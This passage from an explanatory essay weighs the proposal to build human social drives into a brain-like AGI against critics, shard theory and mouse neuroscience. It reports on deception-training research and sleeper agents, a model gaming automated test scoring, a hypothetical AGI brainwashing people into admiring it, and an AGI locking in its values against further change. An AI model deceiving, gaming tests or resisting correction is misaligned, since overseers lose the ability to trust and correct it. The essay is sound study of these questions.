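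The researchers acknowledge that their stories were simple and their second environment was very limited. They also note that a model might deceive itself, or might answer the training sentences differently from other questions that mean the same thing. They next want to try the method on "sleeper agents", models that hide their intentions over a long period. That would be a much harder test, because a model that understood the training might learn to treat Bob like itself in stories about burglars but still deceive people elsewhere.

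## The case that copied human drives would not make an AGI safe

Critics give two reasons why an AGI might be unsafe even if engineers could describe the drives behind human compassion and build them into it. Human kindness may depend on accidents of evolution that a machine would not share, so a copy could leave out something that kindness depends on. Human motives may also be dangerous themselves, in which case an accurate copy would be dangerous too. Editing the drives to make them safer also makes the copy less exact, so it is hard to answer both objections at once.

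### An accident of evolution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the evolutionary objection in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He was replying to people who hope that kindness might emerge from training more or less by itself. They suggest that if an AI is trained among other agents and does better when it treats them well, it may come to care about them. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, and argue that this is because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so the pretenders do worse.

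Soares replies that our ancestors became kind because kinder people had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. But an agent could win trust without caring about anyone. It could build up a long record of honest dealing, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with a promising ally at once. People cannot do the last two, but software perhaps could.

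Some agents might still solve the problem of trust by adopting part of each other's goals, as people do. Soares thinks they could do this in many different ways, depending on how long their patience lasts, what kinds of cheating they notice and what turns tolerance into friendship. For example, the restaurant owner's fish supplier has twice delivered less than she paid for. She complains, gives him another month and then finds somebody else, which most people would consider decent. An agent with slightly different settings might cut him off for life after the first short delivery, or keep forgiving him until the restaurant went bankrupt. People know to watch for the corrupting effect of power, but Soares worries that something quite different might corrupt an AI and that nobody would know to watch for it.

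Soares also thinks empathy may depend on a shortcut in the human brain. People resemble each other, so a person can understand others using whatever she uses to understand herself, and the thought of someone else's pain can easily set off her own. An AI might have many separate parts that do what pain does in us, and it might represent people in a completely different format from itself. The same training could then produce no empathy. He compares people who expect all minds to work like ours to someone who has only seen horses and assumes any good vehicle would taste nice if cooked long enough.

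Finally, an AI might lose its kindness when it revises its own goals to make them consistent. For example, it might be kind only when its camera shows a smiling person, and notice that this is inconsistent. It could start being kind to people it can't see, or it could stop being kind. People also change when they reflect. Someone who enjoys sneering at her opponents, but slightly doubts that she should, may eventually give it up, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. Reflection improves her, but Soares argues that a small difference in how an agent reflects can greatly change what it ends up wanting.

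### Copying the accident on purpose

Byrnes agrees with much of this, so he wants to install social drives rather than wait for them to appear. The accidental origin of kindness is therefore a weak objection to his proposal. English spelling is full of historical accidents that nobody would reinvent from scratch, but a printer can easily copy a dictionary. One of Soares's readers thought "contingent" was a better word than "unnatural", since kindness often occurs in nature. If kindness is contingent, researchers have more reason to find out what it depends on.

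The objection about the brain's shortcut is stronger. The printer has the whole dictionary in front of him, but nobody has a complete list of human drives, and the same drives might do something different in a different kind of mind. Byrnes can reply that a brain-like AGI would, by definition, learn in roughly the way a brain does. This reply is weaker for the version he currently leans towards, in which programmers find the AGI's concept of human distress and label it. Such an AGI need not feel distress itself, so it would lack the overlap between one's own pain and other people's that Soares thinks empathy may need, and the programmers' label would have to fully replace that overlap.

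Byrnes traces his own honesty to a dislike of being confused, an example that also shows how indirectly drives can lead to virtues. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues with himself about whether an AGI could take the same route. His pessimistic side compares the plan to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does something simple in an absurdly complicated way, and doubts that it would survive new technologies or the AGI's changes to itself. His optimistic side replies that the plan may seem convoluted only because nobody has found the right way to describe innate drives. He also says it would be surprising if the best plan copied biology. But until somebody finds a better description, engineers who depart from the biology will not know which parts they can safely change.

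Byrnes says less about reflection. In a footnote, he writes that he thinks an AGI built on his plans would keep its motives when it became able to rewrite itself, if the plans work at all, but that he has not thought about this very carefully. Hinton's argument that a caring AI would not want to stop caring gives this some support, but it is strongest for an agent with a single aim. Byrnes's AGI would want people to feel good, want their approval, enjoy understanding things and take pride in being honest. These desires will sometimes conflict, and the others could override kindness. Soares shows that designers would have to consider how an AGI settles such conflicts, as well as which drives it starts with. He does not show that kindness is likely to be overridden, and he admits that his specific examples are implausible.

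### How exact a copy would have to be

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values have several dimensions and that losing just one could make the future worthless, which is a reason to expect small errors to be serious. His main example is boredom. Suppose the best experience available is worth 10 and the next best is worth 9. An agent that never gets bored will explore for a while, find the experience worth 10 and repeat it forever. An agent that enjoys an experience 20 per cent less with each repetition will switch after the first time, because repeating it would be worth only 8. Yudkowsky thinks most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful, and that wanting novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity.

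He also imagines a mind that feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither. Another mind might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, although he isn't sure this is possible.

These examples count only against a rough or partial copy, since Yudkowsky concludes that a good future requires "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals". Byrnes proposes a partial copy, which would leave out play, love and several other drives. When a reader asked about this, he conceded that if an AGI ended up in charge of everything, whatever its makers had left out of its values might be missing from the future forever. He said it was at least a potential problem if such an AGI felt no connection to laughter or love.

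He added that this might not happen if the AGI deferred to people. A mayor who hates football can still keep the stadium open because other people enjoy the game. Similarly, people could supply the values that the AGI lacked, as long as it respected what they wanted. Most of the copied drives could then be rough approximations, but the AGI's respect for people's wishes would have to be nearly right, because nothing else could make up for a mistake in it.

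*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* is more optimistic about errors. It claims that an AI that is close enough to sharing human values will want to help people, and should therefore come to share those values fully. This depends on what is wrong with the AI at the start. If it wants to give people what they value, but mistakenly thinks they value quiet above everything else, it will correct the mistake when they complain. If it wants quiet for itself more than it wants to help people, the same complaints will give it no reason to change. An error in copying drives would probably affect what the AGI wants as well as what it believes, so the AGI might never correct it. Byrnes's pessimistic side dismisses a similar claim about corrigibility as wishful thinking.

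Differences between people suggest that a copy of human drives does not have to be perfect. Even sisters disagree about how much novelty, company or fairness they want. If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the outcome, a future based on one sister's values would be worthless to the other, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky could reply that both sisters have all the important values and only weigh them differently, whereas a programmer could leave one out. He could also say that neither sister has the power to rebuild the world to her taste, so nobody has seen how much their differences would matter if one of them did.

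Byrnes thinks designers should have some room for error in how strong they make each drive. If sympathy overwhelmed everything else, the AGI would make people feel pleasure whether they wanted it or not, while a weak enough sympathy drive would have no effect. He infers that somewhere in between, sympathy should do something important without crushing the AGI's other motives, though he admits he does not know where this range is. His argument does not prove that the range exists. A drug can be useless at low doses and poisonous at high ones, with no dose that is both safe and effective.

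### Morality as a contest for status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, doubts that even an accurate copy of human motives would be good. In 2021 he complained that many AI alignment researchers imagine everyone resembles a moral philosopher, unsure about right and wrong and eager to work it out. He thinks very few people are like this. His view of the rest comes partly from *The Status Game*, in which the writer Will Storr describes morality as a game where people display virtue to gain status. Storr thinks this is useful because the prospect of status persuades people to put others first. But the rules of the game vary enormously from one society to another, and most people treat their local rules as facts.

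One of Storr's examples is Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium. She was also a eugenicist who thought the community had an urgent duty to stop people she considered unfit from becoming parents. Another is the novelist Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931 and described a kind of rapture in which every question suddenly had an answer. Both had moral feelings. Some of Storr's other evidence is less convincing. He cites a finding that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous, but many living donors give a kidney to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor was.

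Dai worries about powerful AI serving people with motives like these. They might ask it to make them more moral when they mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe, and an AI that did what they wanted would remove those doubts. He wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which researchers solve alignment than of one in which a machine wipes out all life. He later explained that he meant the selfish part and the part that cares most about preventing suffering.

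Dai was writing about human values generally, but his argument also applies to an AGI that wants approval. It would learn which displays of virtue pleased the people around it, probably engineers at a single company, and might come to take pride in those displays. If it had grown up among people who admired Stopes for her views on parenthood, it might have conscientiously promoted eugenics.

One reader replied that Dai was confusing people's values with the morality they profess. The reader thinks people's values are largely genetic and include some concern for others, whereas their professed morality depends on what their group rewards. The reader adds that moral philosophers seek status too, but in a group that awards it differently. If the reader is right, a designer might try to copy the concern for others without the drive for status. Byrnes can't easily do this, because he thinks sympathy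 and the wish for approval come from the same circuit, and he wants the wish for approval to keep sympathy in check.

### Whether status can be an innate goal

Byrnes accepts that people often want status, sometimes very strongly. But he doubts that status can be an innate goal, because the symbol grounding problem makes it too abstract for the genome to specify. He thinks the innate drive is the simpler Approval Reward, which leads people to want status, seek credit for their good deeds, try to avoid blame, follow norms and expect others to follow them. In his view, none of these other desires is just a hidden way of getting status.

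Some people explain apparent exceptions by saying we hide our status-seeking from ourselves because this makes us better at it. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* that there must be a special reason we don't know what laughter is for, since we know why we flinch. Byrnes thinks the purpose of laughter is just harder to work out. He also doubts that evolution could have produced such a specific blind spot. He compares this to asking a programmer to edit the code of an untrained image classifier so that, whatever pictures it later learns from, it ends up confused about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres in particular.

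If Byrnes is right, we have less reason to dismiss people who say they are not trying to impress anyone. Some people stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to despise them for it. Byrnes attributes this to pride, which he thinks also grows out of the wish for approval but can become quite detached from what any real person thinks. For example, someone may care how a cartoon character would judge her.

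This is a good reply to the theory that morality is nothing but competition for status, but it does less to show that an AGI would be safe. An AGI that learned to want status would be no safer than one that wanted it from the start. Arguing the pessimistic side, Byrnes points out that a superintelligence with this motive might brainwash people into adoring it. His plan therefore works only if the AGI's pride in its virtues is stronger than its wish to be admired, even when it doesn't fear getting caught. Pride is not always safe either, since people have often been proud of serving a terrible cause.

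In 2026 a reader raised a related doubt about Byrnes's favourite design, a truth-loving AGI based partly on himself. The reader asked how truth-loving people decide which of countless questions to work on, and suspected that they unconsciously calculate what will bring them status. Byrnes replied that he would also give the AGI long-term goals, such as a good future for living things, which would help it choose. He said that he cares about the future himself, enjoys figuring things out and takes pride in his principles, but would hate to be a benevolent dictator because the responsibility sounds terrifying. His description of his own motives may well be accurate, but it can't settle the reader's question about what really motivates such people.

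Leaving out spite would not solve this problem, because people can do great harm for an ideal without enjoying anyone's suffering. It may also be harder than Byrnes hopes. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he attributed compassion and spite to a single circuit, but he now thinks the friendly and hostile drives may use different cells. One reader suspects that whatever leads an agent to form alliances also leads it to see others as adversaries, and that attempts to separate the two will meet more resistance as the system becomes more capable.

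### When human values meet new ideas

People's values have changed a lot over the centuries, and an AGI's might change much faster. Byrnes imagines one that thinks a hundred times faster than a person, and so does a century of thinking in a year. He calls the choice its programmers would face the value drift dilemma. If they permanently fix some of its values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they may prevent moral progress and make the AGI brittle when its understanding of the world changes. If they don't, they can't predict what it will eventually want.

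Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but he leans towards letting the values change, because humanity already does this. Nobody knows what the next generation will value, and we generally accept that. He has suggested that people could likewise endorse the process by which an AGI's values develop without knowing the outcome. He also expects an AGI to protect the values that matter most to it, since a single mind can foresee how it will change and a whole culture usually can't. This foresight would be an advantage if the AGI's values were good, but it would help make the mistake permanent if they were slightly wrong. Human generations, by contrast, overlap, so older and younger people can argue with each other before either group gets its way.

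Byrnes's pessimistic side suspects that human values are not safe in the long run either. Most people today would refuse to force others into a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences, but he thinks humanity may be slowly moving towards such a future as people get better at obtaining rewards directly. His optimistic side replies that culture drifts more or less at random because nobody is in charge of it. If the pessimistic side is right, an AGI with human drives might end up in the same place much sooner.

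Byrnes thinks philosophy alone, without new technology, might be enough to change an AGI's values. Philosophers' evolutionary debunking arguments use the origins of our values to cast doubt on them. For example, natural selection may have made us believe that we should help our relatives because this helped our genes spread, whether or not the belief was true. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, considers what such arguments mean for AI. If the arguments support drastic changes to human values, an AI that started with those values might reason its way out of them.

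An AGI with copied drives would find it especially easy to apply this argument to itself, because it might be able to read the code that made kindness rewarding, along with Soares's explanation of why kindness evolved. Most people who learn about evolution go on loving their children, which suggests that a desire can survive an argument against the beliefs that go with it. But Soares observes that some people read a few philosophy books and become committed nihilists. Nobody knows which reaction would be more common among AGIs.

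Byrnes does not claim to have answered all these objections. His favourite plan is currently a truth-seeking AGI, but he writes of it, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the other plans he can think of seem even worse. His scenario assumes that a ruthless brain-like AGI already exists, that other groups will probably build one within a year or two, and that attempts to stop them have failed. The programmers then have to choose some reward function, so the dangers of human drives are a reason to reject them only if the programmers know of a safer alternative. If there is still time to stop, the same objections are good reasons not to build the AGI at all. Byrnes says a pause would be great if it succeeded, but he does not expect it to.

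## The case that values come from experience and human data, not from innate drives

Some researchers want a kind AGI as much as Byrnes does but doubt that engineers need to understand human drives to build one. Supporters of shard theory think people learn most of their values from experience, starting from a few simple rewards, so they would rather study how that learning works. Others point out that language models behave in fairly human ways, although nobody gave them human drives. Outside the field, people often suggest raising an AI the way parents raise a child.

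### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in September 2022. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They use *shard* to mean something that grew out of earlier rewards and influences a person's decisions in certain situations. They think a person's values are a collection of shards.

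CHAI's 2022 summary of the idea, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, describes how a shard might form. Your friend smiles, and you find it rewarding. Your brain then credits the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to see your friend or telling a joke, and you become more likely to have similar thoughts in similar situations. Eventually you value the friendship, even though the original reward was only for a smile.

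The innate part could be very crude. Pope and Turner suggest a circuit that rewards the sight of a smile, and a tendency to look at things with large eyes. Suppose a man helps a lost child find her parents at a fair, and she smiles. Making children happy and keeping them safe both tend to produce smiles, so after enough such experiences he comes to care about both.

The theory also explains why people's values seem to change with the situation. Most of the man's rewards for helping children came when the child was in front of him, so a child drowning nearby moves him more than one far away. A woman who knows she will buy too many sweets if she sees them can take a different route through the supermarket. She chooses that route based on her other values, because her liking for sweets has little influence until she is near them.

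Shard theory is hard to test, because it allows almost any set of values given a suitable history, and nobody has a full record of a person's rewards. Pope and Turner say it could not explain somebody who was shy around sunflowers but had no relevant reward in her past. One reader thought it could, since sunflowers might remind her of quiet places away from school or work. A supporter suggested testing the theory's assumptions instead. The theory would be seriously weakened if brains did not learn from reward, or if evolution had built specialised modules into them.

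Two findings about animals count against the purest version of the theory. Hormones change a mother's brain during pregnancy so that she grooms and looks after her young as soon as they are born, even if she has never done so before. And rats that are short of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. A supporter of the theory conceded that built-in mechanisms predict both findings better. Byrnes's account can explain the rats' behavior more easily, because a predictor could learn that the signal means salt, and the hypothalamus could start rewarding that prediction when the body runs short of salt. The finding about mothers matters more for AGI, since Hinton and Zeng's group both start from parental care.

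The podcast AXRP (2023) describes shard theory as a view of alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. If the two are similar enough, people provide a lot of evidence about how rewards turn into values. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research, says the goal is to explain the systematic relationship between an agent's schedule of rewards and the values it learns. Engineers who understood this relationship could try to give an AI good values by choosing its rewards and experiences, without needing to copy the human hypothalamus.

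Nate Soares (So8res) doubts that this would be precise enough. He summarises Turner's proposal for an AI that values diamonds as training it around diamonds and hoping that some concern for diamonds survives. He expects the AI to learn several rough correlates of diamonds instead. If it became powerful, it would probably fill the universe with whatever satisfied those correlates best, which would not be diamond. An AI that learned from human smiles might likewise care about something that only resembles happiness. The same objection applies to Byrnes's circuit, which also starts from crude detectors, but Byrnes can at least reply that in people these detectors have often led to real concern for others.

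### What genes cannot specify

Turner expects the innate part to be simple because of a problem in programming. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he imagines programmers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody knows beforehand where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. So nobody can write a program in advance that counts the trees the AI believes there are.

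The same difficulty arises with genes and the human brain. Genes cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, because the person's concept of death has no predictable location in the brain. Turner concludes that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death. He applies the same argument to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, being swindled and other people's status. Genes can, however, specify a detector for cute faces, because its inputs come from the eye along fixed routes.

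A circuit could still connect to a concept if concepts formed in roughly the same place in everyone. But Turner points out that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so a circuit that connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would probably miss it. Yet blind people care about others, so either there is no such circuit or it is not an important reason why people care about each other.

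Turner first estimated a less than 4 per cent chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he thought there was about an 8 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought. He lowered this to 3 per cent in August 2022, partly because of an old dispute about chicks. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had said that chicks peck by instinct, but his critic Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements chicks make inside the egg. This seems a weak reason to change the estimate, because nearly every chick makes those movements, and genes could still produce pecking through them.

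A reader offered different evidence that experience affects people deeply. In one optical illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Researchers in the 1960s found that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers thought that growing up among buildings with square corners might produce the illusion. If so, experience affects even basic perception, though this does not show that it affects what people want as much.

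Other readers thought genes might have more access than Turner allows. One suggested that genes could in effect store a few examples. To find the concept of a tree, the brain would look for the neuron that responded most strongly to ten pictures of trees. It could find the concept of death in the same way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to do anything. Another participant replied that children often have to learn that death is not just a long sleep. People also have an obvious reason to fear death that does not depend on their genes, since it would prevent nearly everything else they want. The participant gave the example of having an arm turn into a balloon animal, which they would also hate even though evolution did not prepare anyone for it.

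A further objection is that animals could find food, avoid danger and reproduce long before they had a cortex. On this view, the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting bodily signals that older circuits control. When you think about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, your body starts preparing to fight or run, so the thought is already connected to an innate reaction. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas. His position also has to explain why people almost always care about others if genes cannot even build a circuit that rewards thoughts about people, a puzzle he states on his website, TurnTrout.

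### Why Byrnes still expects innate social drives

Byrnes, who gave Turner feedback on the essay, accepts that genes cannot specify in advance where a learned concept will be. But in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, revised in March 2025, he argues that evolution must have solved this problem somehow, because he is quite sure that people have some innate social drives. One example he gives is the wish to be liked and admired. As he understands it, admired members of hunter-gatherer groups tended to become leaders, eat better and have more children, so evolution would have favoured this wish. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Byrnes would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.

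Byrnes also argues from differences between people. Nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails, but people differ a good deal in their sensitivity to pain and hunger. The wish for admiration also varies a lot, and some psychopaths seem to lack it, so he thinks it is more like hunger than like scratching. This argument is weaker than the others, since people also differ greatly in tastes they have obviously learned, such as a taste for opera.

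A supporter of shard theory could explain the wish for admiration differently. Parents who praise a child usually smile at her and hug her too, so praise may become rewarding in itself, much as the sign over the noodle bar did. Byrnes could answer that smiles and hugs must then be rewarding for some innate reason. The two sides would then agree on a good deal. Turner denies only that genes can *directly* specify a reaction to a learned concept, and he expects them to guide what people value indirectly. Byrnes's predictors, which learn from crude innate detectors, are one way this could happen.

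Behaviour genetics, the study of how far genes explain differences between people, does not settle the matter either. *The heritability of human values* (2022) uses it to criticise shard theory, but heritable values would refute only a version of the theory in which genes hardly mattered. A girl might inherit a stronger reward response to smiles than her brother, for example, and so learn different values from similar experiences. A sharper test, proposed by one of Turner's readers, is whether a gene could change how its carriers think about seeking power without having any other visible effect. Such a gene would suggest that genes have fine control over particular values, though it would be hard to show that it did nothing else.

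The remaining dispute is partly about complexity. Turner infers that the innate machinery is relatively simple. In his talk at the Foresight Institute, Byrnes drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty, saying that any explanation of how a reward function leads to revenge or fairness must be far more convoluted than anything he had seen in the literature. Both could be right, because the innate machinery could be simple compared with everything an adult likes and still be very complex for a reward function. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, whereas describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

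According to the same comment, people have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, or four billion connections per gene. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection individually, but a much shorter description may be enough. Researchers have compressed several standard artificial networks by several orders of magnitude and found that, before any training, the compressed versions could perform almost as well as fully trained networks.

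If evolution gets most people to care about others without having access to the concepts those people learn, engineers might be able to do the same with an AI. One of Turner's readers expects the solution to look "ridiculously easy" in hindsight, and Turner hopes to use methods like evolution's. But engineers would have to find out what those methods are, which is a large part of what Byrnes is trying to do.

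### Motives learned from human text

Language models are a more direct challenge to Byrnes, because their developers did not build in innate drives. Suppose the restaurant owner is writing to her fish supplier about his short deliveries. A model that predicts her next sentence well has to account for her annoyance, her liking for him and her belief that he deserves another chance. If somebody asks the model to write such an email, it can use the same patterns to produce something patient and fair. The people who wrote its training text had human drives and human lives, so the model acquires some of what these produce without having either.

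AI safety researchers often warn against assuming that every mind would react as a person does, for example by getting angry if punched. One reader replied that language models are not just any minds, and that people can also make the opposite mistake of refusing to recognise human properties in an imitation that has acquired them.

Human text also contains plenty of malice, and models learn from that too. Another reader mentioned that Owain Evans and colleagues had found a "generalized evil vector" in language models, roughly a pattern of internal activity that goes with many kinds of bad behaviour. The reader suggested that developers might experiment with something like parenting when choosing training text. They could start with children's books before more technical and morally complex material, or label passages with the emotions that go with them, though the reader had tried neither.

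Reinforcement learning can also pull a model's behaviour away from the human text it first learned from. A model that is rewarded whenever its code passes an automatic test may learn to write code that works, or it may learn to find out how the test is scored and satisfy the scoring instead. The human text may make it somewhat reluctant to cheat, but cheating earns the same reward.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would have even less protection, because it would not get its behaviour by imitation. A language model trained to predict text writes what it predicts a person would write. A brain-like AGI would also predict what people do, but it would choose its own actions by how rewarding it expected them to be. Similarly, predicting that her rival will water down his soup does not make the restaurant owner water down her own.

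Byrnes thinks that people mostly imitate those they like or admire, and may deliberately act unlike those they dislike. He attributes much of this to an innate drive for approval. If he is right, an AGI without that drive could watch thousands of kind people and learn to predict them without becoming kind.

Imitation might still give an AGI a good start, but Byrnes expects an agent that keeps learning to drift towards whatever earns the most reward. For example, suppose an AI waiter has learned from text to value honesty about the fish at 6 and flattering the customer's taste at 5. The restaurant rewards it for sales, and honesty earns 4 each time while flattery earns 5. If it corrects its estimate by a fifth of the error each time, like the woman at the noodle bar, the value it puts on honesty falls to 5.6, then 5.28, 5.02 and 4.82. After four honest answers, it prefers flattery. Its developers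 could have kept it honest by ending the training after three, but they couldn't do that with an AGI that learned for as long as it ran.

Shard theory suggests that an agent that values honesty could avoid situations whose rewards would change that value, if it could foresee the effect, as the shopper avoids the sweets. Byrnes similarly thinks an AGI might make its early desires permanent. The outcome would then depend on whether the AGI understood the effect of its rewards before they changed what it wanted.

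### Raising an AGI in a loving family

Parents raise decent adults by loving their children and setting limits, so it seems natural to treat a young AI the same way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, suggests looking to parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers for help with alignment. The psychologist Steven Hayes, in *Moral Education of AI*, compares making AI moral to raising moral humans, and thinks morality has to grow because no rulebook is enough. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, agrees with De Kai that people should think of AI as something they are raising, but disagrees about who the parents are.

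Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against relying on upbringing to give an AI good values in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science fiction show someone described to him. A captain finds the lever that lets a captured alien ship pass through asteroids and moves it to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to raise an AI in a family are making the captain's mistake. A kind upbringing works on children because evolution gave them the machinery to respond to it. People overlook the machinery because every child has it, and notice only the upbringing, which varies.

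He adds that responding to the environment takes more machinery than doing the same thing regardless. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to detect the cold and grow the coat in response. By the same reasoning, programmers would find it easier to make an AI that was always kind than one that became kind if its parents were. Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of languages without proper grammar turn it into a grammatical language.

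One reader objected that the rule fails for general abilities. It is easier to write a program that multiplies any two numbers than one that multiplies every pair of numbers except 6 and 13. Similarly, a general learner might absorb a whole culture without separate machinery for each custom. This is a good objection when applied to learning about kindness, but it does not explain why the learner would want to be kind.

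Language models have made another part of the essay out of date. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers would have to put a teenager's sullen resentment into an AI explicitly, but models can now produce it because they learned from text by and about teenagers. His underlying point still holds, since models can do this only because their developers trained them to predict such text. When a reader asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on its upbringing, he answered that how it did so would depend on how the programmers had designed the young AI.

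Animals provide a rough test of whether upbringing alone can produce human social behaviour. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in their homes, with affection and firm rules, and Byrnes notes that this often ends with someone being maimed. A human home is clearly not enough for these animals. But a chimpanzee has drives of its own that may interfere, so these cases are weaker evidence about an AGI that started without them. Byrnes also imagines raising a rock in a loving family. A rock has no competing drives, but it also cannot learn, whereas an AGI would learn quickly and its programmers would have chosen what it found rewarding.

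Severely deprived children have human drives but lack a normal upbringing. Byrnes cites feral children and the children of a Romanian orphanage as extreme evidence that the early environment matters. One of Turner's readers guessed that feral children have serious mental problems mainly because they never learned to think in language, not because they lack human values. This guess is hard to test because neglected children miss out on both conversation and affection. Either way, human drives alone do not reliably produce a healthy adult.

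Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if the AGI already had human social drives, as Jilk and his colleagues proposed. But he doubts that it is necessary or practical, since a company that waited for people to talk to its AGI might fall behind rivals that skipped this step, rightly or wrongly.

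## How much of human kindness is innate, and how much of it is understood

Byrnes's proposal depends on whether people have innate social drives and on how well anyone understands them. People who argue about this often conflate three claims: that some human social drives are innate, that these drives make people kind, given an ordinary life, and that somebody could now write them down. The first and most modest claim has good support, mostly from studies of mice, but the evidence gets thinner as the claims get stronger.

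### Cells for parenting, fighting and company

Researchers can switch particular cells in a mouse's brain on or off and watch what the animal does. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, whereas fathers look after them. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) identifies cells that become active when mice of either sex care for pups. The cells contain galanin, a small signalling molecule, and are in the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes expects to find his person signal.

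To find out whether parenting depends on the galanin cells, the researchers killed them. Of 14 males that lost more than half of the cells, only two behaved like fathers three weeks after mating, compared with nine of 12 littermates that still had theirs. Killing a similar number of another type of cell in the same area had no effect on parenting. The researchers also used light to activate the galanin cells in six males that had never mated, each time the male touched a pup with its snout. These males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but in only two of 18 with it, and they often groomed the pups instead.

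Male mice normally switch from attacking pups to caring for them on a schedule after mating. Males still attacked pups 10 to 12 days after mating. By days 17 to 20, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half behaved like fathers. A male mouse presumably doesn't know that mating leads to pups, so he can't have worked out that he should stop. Males that had never mated often cared for pups if they were bred to be unable to detect certain pheromones, so the attacks seem to depend on a chemical signal.

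Even in mice, parenting involves more than one drive. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, showed that the galanin cells form separate pools that connect to different parts of the brain. Activating one pool made mice groom pups more. Activating another made them climb over a barrier to reach pups more often, but virgin males still attacked the pups they reached. Activating a third had almost no effect on how mice treated pups, but reduced some interactions with other adults, including fights between males. Most of these tests used 8 to 13 animals.

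In mice, wanting to be near the young and being gentle with them depend on different cells. This complicates Hinton's proposal to give machines a maternal instinct, because copying only the wish to be near people would not protect them.

Fighting has its own circuit in the brain. When researchers activate cells in one small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, mice immediately attack even targets they would normally leave alone. When researchers silence the cells, the mice stop fighting. Stimulating the same region can also provoke aggression in cats, chickens, opossums and monkeys. Mice also learn to poke their noses into a hole for a chance to attack another mouse, which suggests they find fighting rewarding.

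The mouse results are mildly encouraging for Byrnes's hope of leaving out the hostile drives, since care and attack depend partly on different cells. But the two systems interact. Activating the galanin cells made males fight each other less, and some females that had never mated began to attack pups when they lost those cells. The experiments also don't address spite, because a mouse may enjoy attacking without caring how its opponent feels.

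Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied the need for company. They kept female mice alone for up to five days and then returned them to their sisters. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with the others, much as a hungry animal eats more. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

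Liu and colleagues found one group of hypothalamic cells that were active when a mouse was alone, and another that became active when it had company again. Activating the isolation cells in mice that already had company made them seek more contact. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, so the feeling was probably unpleasant. Silencing the same cells in isolated mice made them less eager for company. Activating the reunion cells also reduced the need for company, and the mice seemed to like it. Unexpectedly, silencing the reunion cells didn't make the mice want more company. The researchers suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that mice also have another way of sensing when they have had enough company.

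Mice rely mainly on touch to tell whether they are alone. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider wanted company as much as mice that had lived entirely alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after running through the soft tunnel 30 times, they wanted less company. As they ran through it, more than 90 per cent of the 15 isolation neurons observed became less active.

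This result closely fits Byrnes's idea of crude detectors. Genes can't specify a detector for a mouse's sisters, but they can specify one for gentle touch, and a mouse that feels gentle touch in the nest is usually with her sisters. The experiment also shows how easily something other than company can trigger such a detector, since the mouse was still alone. If soft fabric can partly satisfy a mouse's need for company, a clever machine with a similar drive might also find a substitute.

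The need for company also depends on genes. It varied widely among the six strains of mice that Liu and colleagues compared, and the isolation cells were more active in a strain with a strong need than in one with a moderate need. Only the first of these two strains preferred the cloth tunnel, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

### From mice to people

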